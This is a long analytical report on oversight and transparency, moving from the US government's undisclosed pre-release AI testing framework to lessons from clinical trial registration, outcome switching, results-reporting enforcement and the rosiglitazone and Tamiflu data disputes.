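The US government also keeps some of its oversight of AI developers secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework around August 1 but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text, the names of participants and the legal basis, then sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

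On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement with the non-profit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of records and its legal grounds for withholding each.

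| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs about "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

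The government didn't cite security as a reason for withholding the record on legal authority. Confidential legal advice is a recognised ground for secrecy, but it protects officials' discussions rather than protecting the public from attack. The government could withhold the draft and still explain which law allows the framework.

The security case for withholding the other records is mixed. A list of trusted partners might help a spy find the least secure company with early access, but Anthropic named its own 11 launch partners in April and evidently thought that risk acceptable. The framework may describe tests that a developer could learn to game, but an attacker seems unlikely to gain anything from knowing which models it covers, how long officials have to examine them, or whether and how a company can appeal. American law requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can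 reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government said none of the 60 pages contained such a part, and no court appears to have ruled on that claim yet.

These rules matter because the framework may be less voluntary than its name suggests. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the NSA's involvement is sensible, and it may well be. But without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had fallen out of favour.

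The public has also lost results it used to get. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the unit had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). A report that explained how to get dangerous help from a model would be worth withholding. But withholding one like the DeepSeek evaluation the unit published in September 2025 would keep little from attackers, who could download the models' weights and run their own tests.

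## Clinical trials: registering a study before its results are known

Medical researchers could once measure a drug's effects in many ways and report only the results that looked best. AI developers have much the same freedom now. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers who want to publish a clinical trial to record publicly, before enrolling any patients, how they will judge the treatment. Far more researchers now file these records, but journals often do nothing when a published paper contradicts its record.

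### How registration works

Before a trial starts, the lead researcher or the organisation responsible for it fills in an online form at a public registry. The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The form has fields for the treatment, what the researchers will compare it with, the disease, who can take part, the planned number of participants, the funder and the planned start date. The registry adds a date and a unique number.

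The outcomes are the most useful fields for outside scrutiny. The primary outcome is the main measure researchers will use to judge the treatment, and secondary outcomes are additional measures. Each should include a time, as in "blood pressure at 12 months", because a drug can look effective after six months but not after twelve.

Researchers can edit an entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions. A reader can therefore check a published paper in five steps:

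1. Find the registration number in the paper and look up the entry.
2. Compare the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled.
3. Open the last version from before that date and list its outcomes.
4. Look for each of them in the paper, with the same measurement at the same time.
5. Look for outcomes that weren't on the list, and see whether the researchers say they added them later.

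Outcome switching means reporting a different measure from the pre-specified one without saying so. Researchers can have a good reason to change an outcome, such as learning halfway through a trial that a blood test is unreliable, and they can explain the change in the paper.

### Why one outcome has to come first

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a useless drug would produce one at least as good no more than 5% of the time. That risk of a false success is tolerable for one outcome, but it grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If a trial tests k independent outcomes, a useless drug fails on all of them with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

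| Outcomes tested | Chance that a useless drug "succeeds" on at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

A team that measures ten outcomes and writes its paper about the best one can present a useless drug as a success 40% of the time. If the team must name one primary outcome in advance and stick to it, the risk falls back to 5%, however many other outcomes it measures.

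The true figure for ten outcomes could be lower or higher. Outcomes in a trial tend to be correlated, which makes a false success less likely. Many trials also use a two-sided test, which splits the 5% between apparent benefit and apparent harm. That leaves a 2.5% chance of a false benefit on each outcome, or a 22% chance of at least one across ten. But researchers can also choose among time points, groups of patients and ways of combining outcomes, and each choice gives them another chance to find an apparent benefit.

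Before journals required registration, researchers often changed a trial's outcomes between the plan and the published paper. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan and colleagues, 2004) compared published papers with the original plans for the trials, which Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

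### The journal editors' rule

In 1997, Congress ordered the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry opened in 2000, but De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues complained in *Update on Trials Registration* (2005) that some drug companies had entered phrases such as "investigational drug" where the law required the drug's name.

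The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had more power over researchers. In its 2004 statement *Clinical Trial Registration*, the ICMJE announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005. Trials already under way had until September 13 to register.

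The editors expected companies to object that registration would reveal their research plans to competitors, a concern AI developers also cite. The editors answered that greater public confidence in research would make up for this, but they offered no evidence. They partly accommodated the concern by initially exempting the earliest trials, which test for toxicity or study how the body processes a drug, and by letting each editor decide about other exploratory studies.

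The rule increased registrations immediately. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect and more than 40,000 by April 2007. Companies need leading journals to persuade doctors, and academics need them to advance their careers, so the threat to refuse their papers gave both a strong reason to comply. In July 2008 the committee extended the rule to the early trials it had exempted.

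Compliance was much less impressive when outsiders looked at the entries. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from journals with the highest impact factors. Only 147 (45.5%) were adequately registered. Another 89 were not registered at all, 48 were registered after the trial was over, and 39 were registered without a clear primary outcome. Mathieu and colleagues used a fairly lenient standard, accepting any registration before the end of the trial, whereas the editors' rule required it before the first patient enrolled.

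Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues could assess whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in 23 of these, and it did in 19. If researchers changed outcomes for reasons unrelated to the results, a split at least that favourable would occur about once in 770 tries. Without the registry, nobody outside these trials would have known about the changes.

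### Heart trials before and after 2000

If pre-specification stops researchers from picking their best result, registered trials should report fewer successes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) gives an example from 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

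The researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, they found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. If they had been free to present that outcome as the main result, they could have announced a success in about half the later trials, close to the rate in the earlier ones.

This shows that outcome switching could have produced the earlier results, but not that it did. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, since a difference this large would arise by luck only about once in 2,000 times. But registration coincides perfectly with the date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the fall, and 55 trials are too few to separate the possible causes. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show causation.

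Better standard care is one of the more plausible alternative explanations. Doctors were getting better at treating heart disease, so a new drug had fewer heart attacks left to prevent. The NHLBI also became more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The agency may have chosen questions with less certain answers.

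Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another effective treatment, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier trials. Earlier researchers probably hadn't left failed trials unpublished either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

The study's tables raise further doubts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many were probably enrolling patients before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers registered them before publication, but not at the start, when journals would later require it. Registering late could still have constrained researchers who hadn't yet seen the results, but it was a weaker form of registration. The 25 trials also weren't all independent tests. Ten came from four grants, and five tested hormone treatment after menopause,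 an idea that failed repeatedly.

The earlier trials also tended to have easier targets. About 16 of the 30 judged a treatment by measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Lowering someone's blood pressure is usually easier than preventing a death. But the easier targets explain little of the change. Among trials that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

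Registration probably contributed to the drop from 57% to 8%, because it removed an opportunity that researchers in other fields were demonstrably using. But the size of the drop is a poor estimate of registration's effect.

### Does registration weaken a sponsor's influence?

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) makes a better comparison, between trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, compared with one of the three trials with other funding.

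In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked about 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when it was tested against the same drugs without the manufacturer's involvement. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between trials using different symptom scales.

| Trials | Advantage to the sponsor's drug (standard deviations) |
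|---|---|
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not registered in advance | 0.19 |
| Registered in advance | 0.00 |

The fall after 2005 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the 10% level. These comparisons overlap heavily, because registered trials came out about ten years later on average. Oostrom notes that other things changed over the same years. In 2007 Congress required researchers to report the results of many trials, and publication rates rose. She calls the evidence for registration suggestive, which seems right.

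Most of the sponsors' advantage in her study seems to have come from leaving unfavourable trials unpublished. Outcome switching isn't the main explanation, because she used the same standard measures of symptoms throughout. Registration alone can't force a company to publish a bad result, but it creates a public record that the trial took place. That record makes it much harder for a company to hide bad news by appearing to have no news, as managers can in Dye's model.

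Decker and Ottaviani's *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* analysed results reported to ClinicalTrials.gov from trials of drugs awaiting approval. Among trials not registered in advance, suspiciously many results fell just on the favourable side of the significance threshold. Trials registered in advance showed no such excess. This is consistent with registration preventing researchers from massaging their results, but careful researchers may also be more likely to register on time. In that case, timely registration would help readers identify trustworthy researchers without changing how honestly anyone reports results.

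### COMPare: outsiders check the journals

Most studies of outcome switching count cases years later. In late 2015, a team based at the University of Oxford tried to correct it as it happened. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Each trial took one to seven hours to check. One researcher extracted the outcomes, a second verified them, and a senior academic repeated the work. They used the trial's full plan, or protocol, if a version from before the trial was public, and the registry entry if not.

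The team sent the journal a short letter for publication whenever a paper failed to report a pre-specified outcome correctly or added a new one without disclosing it. It judged papers against CONSORT, reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change outcomes if they disclose the change and give a reason.

The team found problems requiring a letter in 58 of the 67 trials, or 87%. The papers correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them.

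| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% figure makes the papers sound more misleading than they probably were. The trials pre-specified about 14 outcomes each, so there were many chances to break the guidelines, and a missing secondary outcome may have no bearing on whether the drug works. Only 13 trials left a primary outcome unreported. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether a change made the treatment look better or could harm patients.

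The journals' replies are more troubling. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter and wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. It also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry, though this can take up to seven hours. *JAMA* also rejected every letter, and suggested that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who oversee registries. Both journals said they lacked space for every pre-specified outcome, yet their papers included several outcomes that had not been pre-specified.

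*The Lancet* published most of the letters COMPare sent it, usually with a reply from the trial's authors, but after an average delay of 150 days. *Annals* put all of its COMPare letters online, then advised readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments. After that, no trial authors at *Annals* answered the team's concerns about their outcomes. Of the 58 trials, only one, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcome reporting.

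Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. *Annals* wrote that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship" and that registry entries could be vague or out of date. An editor may well know more about a trial than its registry entry shows. But *Annals* said it relied on protocols, and none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial. One paper said its protocol was available on request, but when the COMPare team asked, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement and later required authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

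The editors also found few mistakes in the team's work. *New England Journal of Medicine* editors sent journalists a list of six supposed errors about one trial. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Goldacre and colleagues, who published all their data, acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

Registration had therefore given outsiders enough information to find errors, but the journals had little reason to act on them. An editor who publishes a correction admits that the journal missed the problem, and nobody above the editor can require one.

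Giving peer reviewers a trial's registration details might help, since changing a paper is less embarrassing before publication. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, by Jones, Adams and colleagues, tested this in a randomised trial at 13 journals. At a randomly chosen point, each journal began giving its reviewers a sheet, also visible to editors, with the trial's registration date and registered primary outcomes. With the sheet, 40% of accepted papers had primary outcomes that matched a clear, timely registration, compared with 38% without it. The estimate was imprecise, but an improvement of more than about 15 percentage points looks unlikely.

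### Registration twenty years later

In *Prospective Registration of Trials*, Mongin, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues examined 1,093 rheumatology trials and found that the share registered on time rose from 13% of the 15 trials published in 2009 to 73% of those published in 2022. But journals that supported the editors' rule still broke it for 16% of the rheumatology trials they published in 2022.

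In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined 130 trials drawn at random from all those published in 2024, in any specialty or journal. Researchers had registered 69 of them (53%) before the trial started or within 30 days afterwards, compared with an earlier estimate of 21% for trials published between 2005 and 2017. But 24 of the 69 (35%) had discrepancies between their registered and published primary outcomes, about the same rate that Mathieu and colleagues found among trials published in 2008. Only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) had both a timely registration and a published primary outcome that matched it.

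In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, Nelson, Tse and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine found somewhat better compliance, with 83% of 434 articles from 2024 giving a registration number. They looked more closely at 100 of the articles with a number and found that researchers had registered 23 of the trials late and that 18.5% of the published primary outcomes disagreed with the registry. The difference between the two studies is smaller than it first appears, because Nelson and colleagues checked timing only for trials with a number. In the other study's random sample, 28% of the trials that had their own registration were registered late.

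The measured rate of outcome switching also depends on which version of a registry entry researchers check. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, from October 2026, compared original outcomes with final ones and found major changes to primary outcomes in 26 of 54 trials. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, published in May, compared papers with the last update to the registry and found discrepancies in primary outcomes in only 8 of 45. The fields differ and both samples are small. But a comparison with the last update will miss outcome switching if someone edited the entry to match the results before publishing.

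Some late registration is probably innocent. When Mongin and colleagues surveyed researchers who had registered late, 45% said they hadn't known about the requirement or hadn't realised it applied to their trial. Only about one in nine of those invited replied, and people who had registered late to hide something would be unlikely to say so.

Journals are also badly placed to enforce the rule, because they first see most trials years after the deadline has passed. An editor must then either reject a finished study that may be useful to patients or overlook the breach. Rejection often achieves little, since most of the improperly registered trials that *The BMJ* turned away later appeared in other journals affiliated with the same committee. The researchers surveyed by Mongin and colleagues favoured making registration a condition of ethics approval. An ethics committee has to approve a trial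 before it begins, so it could withhold approval until the trial is registered.

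## Clinical trials: compelling the release of results

Researchers who register a trial can still withhold its results. Antidepressants provide some of the best evidence of how much that can mislead doctors. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the manufacturer must report the results of its earlier trials, including the failures. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the agency's files, involving 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for published versions.

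| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have seen a positive result in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. According to the FDA, the drugs had succeeded in only 38 of 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs worked better than a placebo in the FDA's data, but their average effect was 32% larger in the journals. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

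Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration fell from about a third to about a fifth. One drug, vilazodone, accounted for most of the remaining problem. Journals published both of its positive trials and none of its five negative ones.

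None of those five trials had a registry number. All eight negative trials that did have one appeared in a journal, although the paper covering two of them made the drug look successful. This suggests that registration helps, but the unregistered trials were mostly older, and journals may have become more willing to publish failures since.

### What American law requires

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires researchers to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified the requirements and extended them to trials of drugs that were never approved. Until then, a company that abandoned a drug before approval generally didn't have to post its trial results.

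The duty falls on a "responsible party", usually the company or university that started the trial, which may pass it to the lead researcher. According to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, the law covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices with at least one American site, and some foreign trials. It exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The responsible party must report the primary and secondary outcomes and any adverse events, meaning harm to patients during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it.

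Results are due one year after researchers collect the last measurement for the primary outcome. If the FDA hasn't approved the product, or the company is seeking approval for a new use, the company can usually file a certificate to delay the deadline by up to two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversees the registry, can also grant an extension for good cause.

Enforcement usually starts with a private warning, called a pre-notice, that the FDA will check the trial again in 30 days. If the results are still missing, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance and seek a fine of up to $10,000. If they are still missing 30 days after that notice, it can seek up to $10,000 for each additional day. These amounts rise with inflation. The government can also withhold research grants.

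### How many trials comply

In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law probably covered. Only 13% had posted results within a year, and 38% had done so by September 2013. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that about 80% of industry-funded trials had posted results or had a valid legal reason to delay, compared with about half of NIH-funded trials and somewhat fewer of those funded by universities and other government bodies.

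Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020) studied the first trials due to report under the 2017 rule. They found that 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results on time and 64% had posted them by September 2019. The improvement over Anderson and colleagues' headline figures is smaller than it looks, because those figures did not allow for certificates of delay. The share posted on time did not rise after July 2018.

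| Count | Posted within the deadline | Posted at all |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in 2008–2012 | 13% (within a year, ignoring lawful delays) | 38% |
| Trials due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% |
| FDA analysis announced in April 2026 | Not given | 70% |

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials "highly likely" to be covered by the law and past their deadline had no results. This was probably a modest improvement on the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency didn't say which years it had examined, or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices. In August, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that studies of drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 had also taken more than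 a year on average to post results, although some of those delays would have been lawful.

Europe has a similar problem. *Key Finding*, a brief from a medical news site (Pkhakadze, 2026), puts on-time posting there at 48% and mentions new enforcement measures by the European Medicines Agency.

A law requiring trial results to be reported can make a big difference even if people often break it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined British trials on the American registry, and the researchers thought the law covered only a handful of them. In October 2020, about 90% of the trials had no results on the registry, although the universities may have reported some results elsewhere.

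Compliance is much better among trials that companies use to win approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the 2007 law took effect. The share with results on the registry rose from 10% of the 101 earlier trials to 100% of the 41 later ones. Journals had omitted or misrepresented 17 of the 29 unsuccessful trials from before the law, compared with one of the six from after it. A difference that favourable would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the law made journals more accurate, though the rise in posting is much clearer. Companies must certify compliance with the registry rules when they apply to sell a drug, which is when they most need the FDA's goodwill.

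### Letters work, but the FDA sends few

Between 2013 and spring 2026, the FDA issued 232 pre-notices and eight notices of noncompliance but no fines, according to McDermott. In October 2026 it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The few letters the FDA sends appear to work very well. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice the agency had sent up to April 2021. Of the 57 recipients with missing results, more than 90% had posted them by that August. Half of those who responded took about three weeks or less. The first three recipients of a public notice posted their results within a month.

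The FDA chose which trials to pursue, so the recipients of its letters may have been unusually easy to persuade. A randomised trial published in *The BMJ* in 2014 gives a better estimate of the effect of a simple reminder. Annabel Maruani and colleagues emailed the researchers responsible for 190 trials without results and did not contact those responsible for another 189. Six months later, 24% of the first group had posted results, compared with 14% of the second. Reminders help, but the much higher response to the FDA's letters suggests that their effect depends on who sends them.

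In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. These reminders come one step before a pre-notice. The agency sends about 18 pre-notices a year on average, and at that rate it would need more than 160 years to send one for each trial. A sponsor that misses the deadline is therefore unlikely to get a pre-notice, and if it does get one, it can usually avoid a fine by posting the results then.

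Daily fines cannot start until 30 days after the FDA issues a public notice, and by December 2021 it had issued just three. This makes one widely quoted figure misleading. Researchers at Oxford run a public tracker that names overdue trials and adds up possible fines. The total had reached $26 billion by that month, and the government had collected none of it, according to UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator* (2021). The FDA could not have collected anything close to that amount without sending thousands more notices.

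In a 2024 reply to campaigners who wanted at least 250 pre-notices a year, the FDA wrote that staff had to read confidential files to confirm that the law covered each trial. It also said that it had to prove a violation before imposing a fine, and that the company could then appeal. These are fair reasons to limit fines, but they don't explain why the agency has never imposed one. The campaigners did get the FDA to publish all its past pre-notices in December 2023, and it now adds new ones every quarter.

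Publicity alone seems to have done less. The Oxford tracker was already running during the months when DeVito and colleagues found no improvement. It may have prompted individual universities to catch up, but it didn't visibly raise the national rate.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said companies were suppressing bad results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise sponsors, instead blame most lapses on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible, in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. They have clients to defend, but the evidence mostly supports them. Universities, which usually have less money at stake in a bad result, complied less often than companies, and most sponsors that received a pre-notice posted their results quickly. A company hiding dangerous results might still be among those that don't respond, so a high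 compliance rate would not rule out the worst cases.

### The case of rosiglitazone

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) started posting trial results three years before Congress required it. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for hiding trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine had failed to help children and adolescents. GSK settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials in an online register. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another study of the FDA's antidepressant files, found that the agency's public documents left out key figures for nine unsuccessful trials. The study got the data for four of them from GSK's register.

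The register also covered rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GSK sold as Avandia. The FDA had approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Heart disease is a leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so a drug that controlled blood sugar but caused heart attacks could do more harm than good. No single trial in the register was large enough to detect a modest increase in risk.

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials, most of which no journal had published. In May 2007 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than on a placebo or another treatment. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% higher.

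| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks in comparison groups | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) | 1.65 |
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) | 1.33 |
| Smaller trials | 44 of 10,285 (0.43%) | 22 of 6,106 (0.36%) | 1.45 |
| All, simply added together | 86 of 14,376 (0.60%) | 72 of 11,635 (0.62%) | 0.97 |
| All, compared within each trial | | | 1.43 |

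Adding up the patients across trials misleadingly makes rosiglitazone look slightly safer than the alternatives. ADOPT lasted for years, recorded many heart attacks and put two-thirds of its patients in the comparison groups, while most of the smaller trials were short and put more patients on rosiglitazone. The total therefore compares many patients who took the drug for a few months with many who took something else for years.

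Nissen and Wolski avoided this by making the comparison within each trial. In ADOPT, for example, 33.5% of the patients took rosiglitazone. If the drug made no difference, those patients should have had about 33.5% of the 68 heart attacks, or 22.8, but they had 27. Nissen and Wolski added up these gaps across the trials and adjusted for how much chance could have contributed to each. Their published figures imply a total excess of only about 13 heart attacks.

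With so few events, the result depended on the statistical method. George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul reanalysed the data later in 2007, using methods that could include trials with no heart attacks, and got smaller odds ratios that were no longer statistically significant. Critics also pointed out that few of the trials were designed to study the heart, so doctors might have recorded heart attacks inconsistently. Nissen and Wolski had only summary data, and acknowledged that they couldn't check individual patients' records or see when each heart attack had happened.

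The FDA issued a safety alert on the day the study appeared. It had known of a possible problem since August 2006, when GSK gave it a similar analysis showing a 31% higher rate of reduced blood flow to the heart. In July 2007, the agency's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased this risk, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. The FDA added its strongest type of warning in November.

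In 2009 GSK published the final results of RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients that it had designed to study rosiglitazone's effects on the heart. The estimated rate of heart attacks was 14% higher on the drug, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase. The rate of heart failure was twice as high. An FDA reviewer then examined the patient records and argued that the investigators had handled some cases in ways that favoured the drug. In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who couldn't control their diabetes with other drugs, and European regulators suspended sales.

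Researchers at Duke University later reassessed the RECORD cases and got much the same result as the original trial. The FDA concluded that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attack compared with standard diabetes drugs, and lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

By 2020, GSK had shared individual patient records with outside researchers. In a paper in *The BMJ*, Joshua Wallach and colleagues used these records to reanalyse 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They found a clear increase in heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54, but the odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.17 and could have been due to chance. They also found more heart attacks in the patient records than in GSK's summaries.

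Nissen and Wolski probably overestimated the heart attack risk, and some patients may have given up a drug that suited them. Publishing their analysis was still worthwhile because it forced regulators to address publicly a risk that GSK had raised with them privately. In 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not greatly increase the risk of heart disease. Some of the resulting trials found that newer drugs protected the heart.

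The register also relied on GSK to be honest and thorough. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to withholding some of its safety data on rosiglitazone from the FDA.

### What full reports add: Tamiflu

The errors in GSK's summaries make it unclear how much outsiders can learn without the underlying documents. The FDA wrote in its 2024 letter that it is generally impossible to judge a product's safety or effectiveness from the results posted for a single trial. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the posted results of large trials with the corresponding papers in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. Posting made those discrepancies visible, but a reader with two conflicting summaries can't tell which is right.

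Clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of a trial that companies write for regulators, can help. They can run to thousands of pages and normally include the trial's plan and later changes to it, the forms doctors filled in, and descriptions of serious harms to individual patients.

Researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, spent more than four years trying to get these reports for Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by Roche. Governments had stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone had spent £424 million. An earlier Cochrane review had concluded, from a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials, that Tamiflu prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in a journal.

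The Cochrane team asked for the paper's data and was referred to Roche, which offered partial access under a confidentiality agreement. The team refused. The European Medicines Agency began releasing parts of some reports in 2011, and Roche handed over the full set of reports in 2013 after a public campaign led by *The BMJ*.

Tom Jefferson and colleagues published the new review in April 2014. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The reports also showed that the claim about pneumonia was weak, because many trials had relied on patients' own accounts, without an X-ray or other confirmation. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, Tamiflu had no statistically significant effect on pneumonia.

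The team had already found an omission about harms. A paper on one of the best-known trials stated that Tamiflu had caused no serious adverse events, but study reports on that trial and another listed ten such events, three of which investigators had classed as possibly related to the drug.

Researchers continued to disagree about Tamiflu after they gained access to the data. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, whose funding came indirectly from Roche, analysed individual patients' records and found that the drug cut hospital admissions by 63% among people with confirmed influenza. The Cochrane team had analysed everyone in the trials, since doctors usually prescribe Tamiflu before they know whether a patient has influenza. In 2023 Ryan Hanula and colleagues combined 15 trials and found no statistically significant reduction in admissions, even among people with confirmed infections. Researchers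 now disagree about which patients to count and how to analyse the data, and others can judge both sides.

The practical effects came slowly. By 2014 governments had already bought their stockpiles of Tamiflu, and the World Health Organization did not downgrade the drug on its list of essential medicines until 2017. From 2015 European regulators had a policy of publishing clinical study reports for new drugs, although they suspended most of this work for several years.

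### Data, skilled readers and a regulator

Nissen and Wolski could combine 42 trials because "heart attack" meant roughly the same thing in each and every trial had a comparison group. GSK's register would have been far less useful if each team had invented its own measure of harm. AI developers often choose their own safety tests, so an outsider could seldom pool the results from their system cards in this way.

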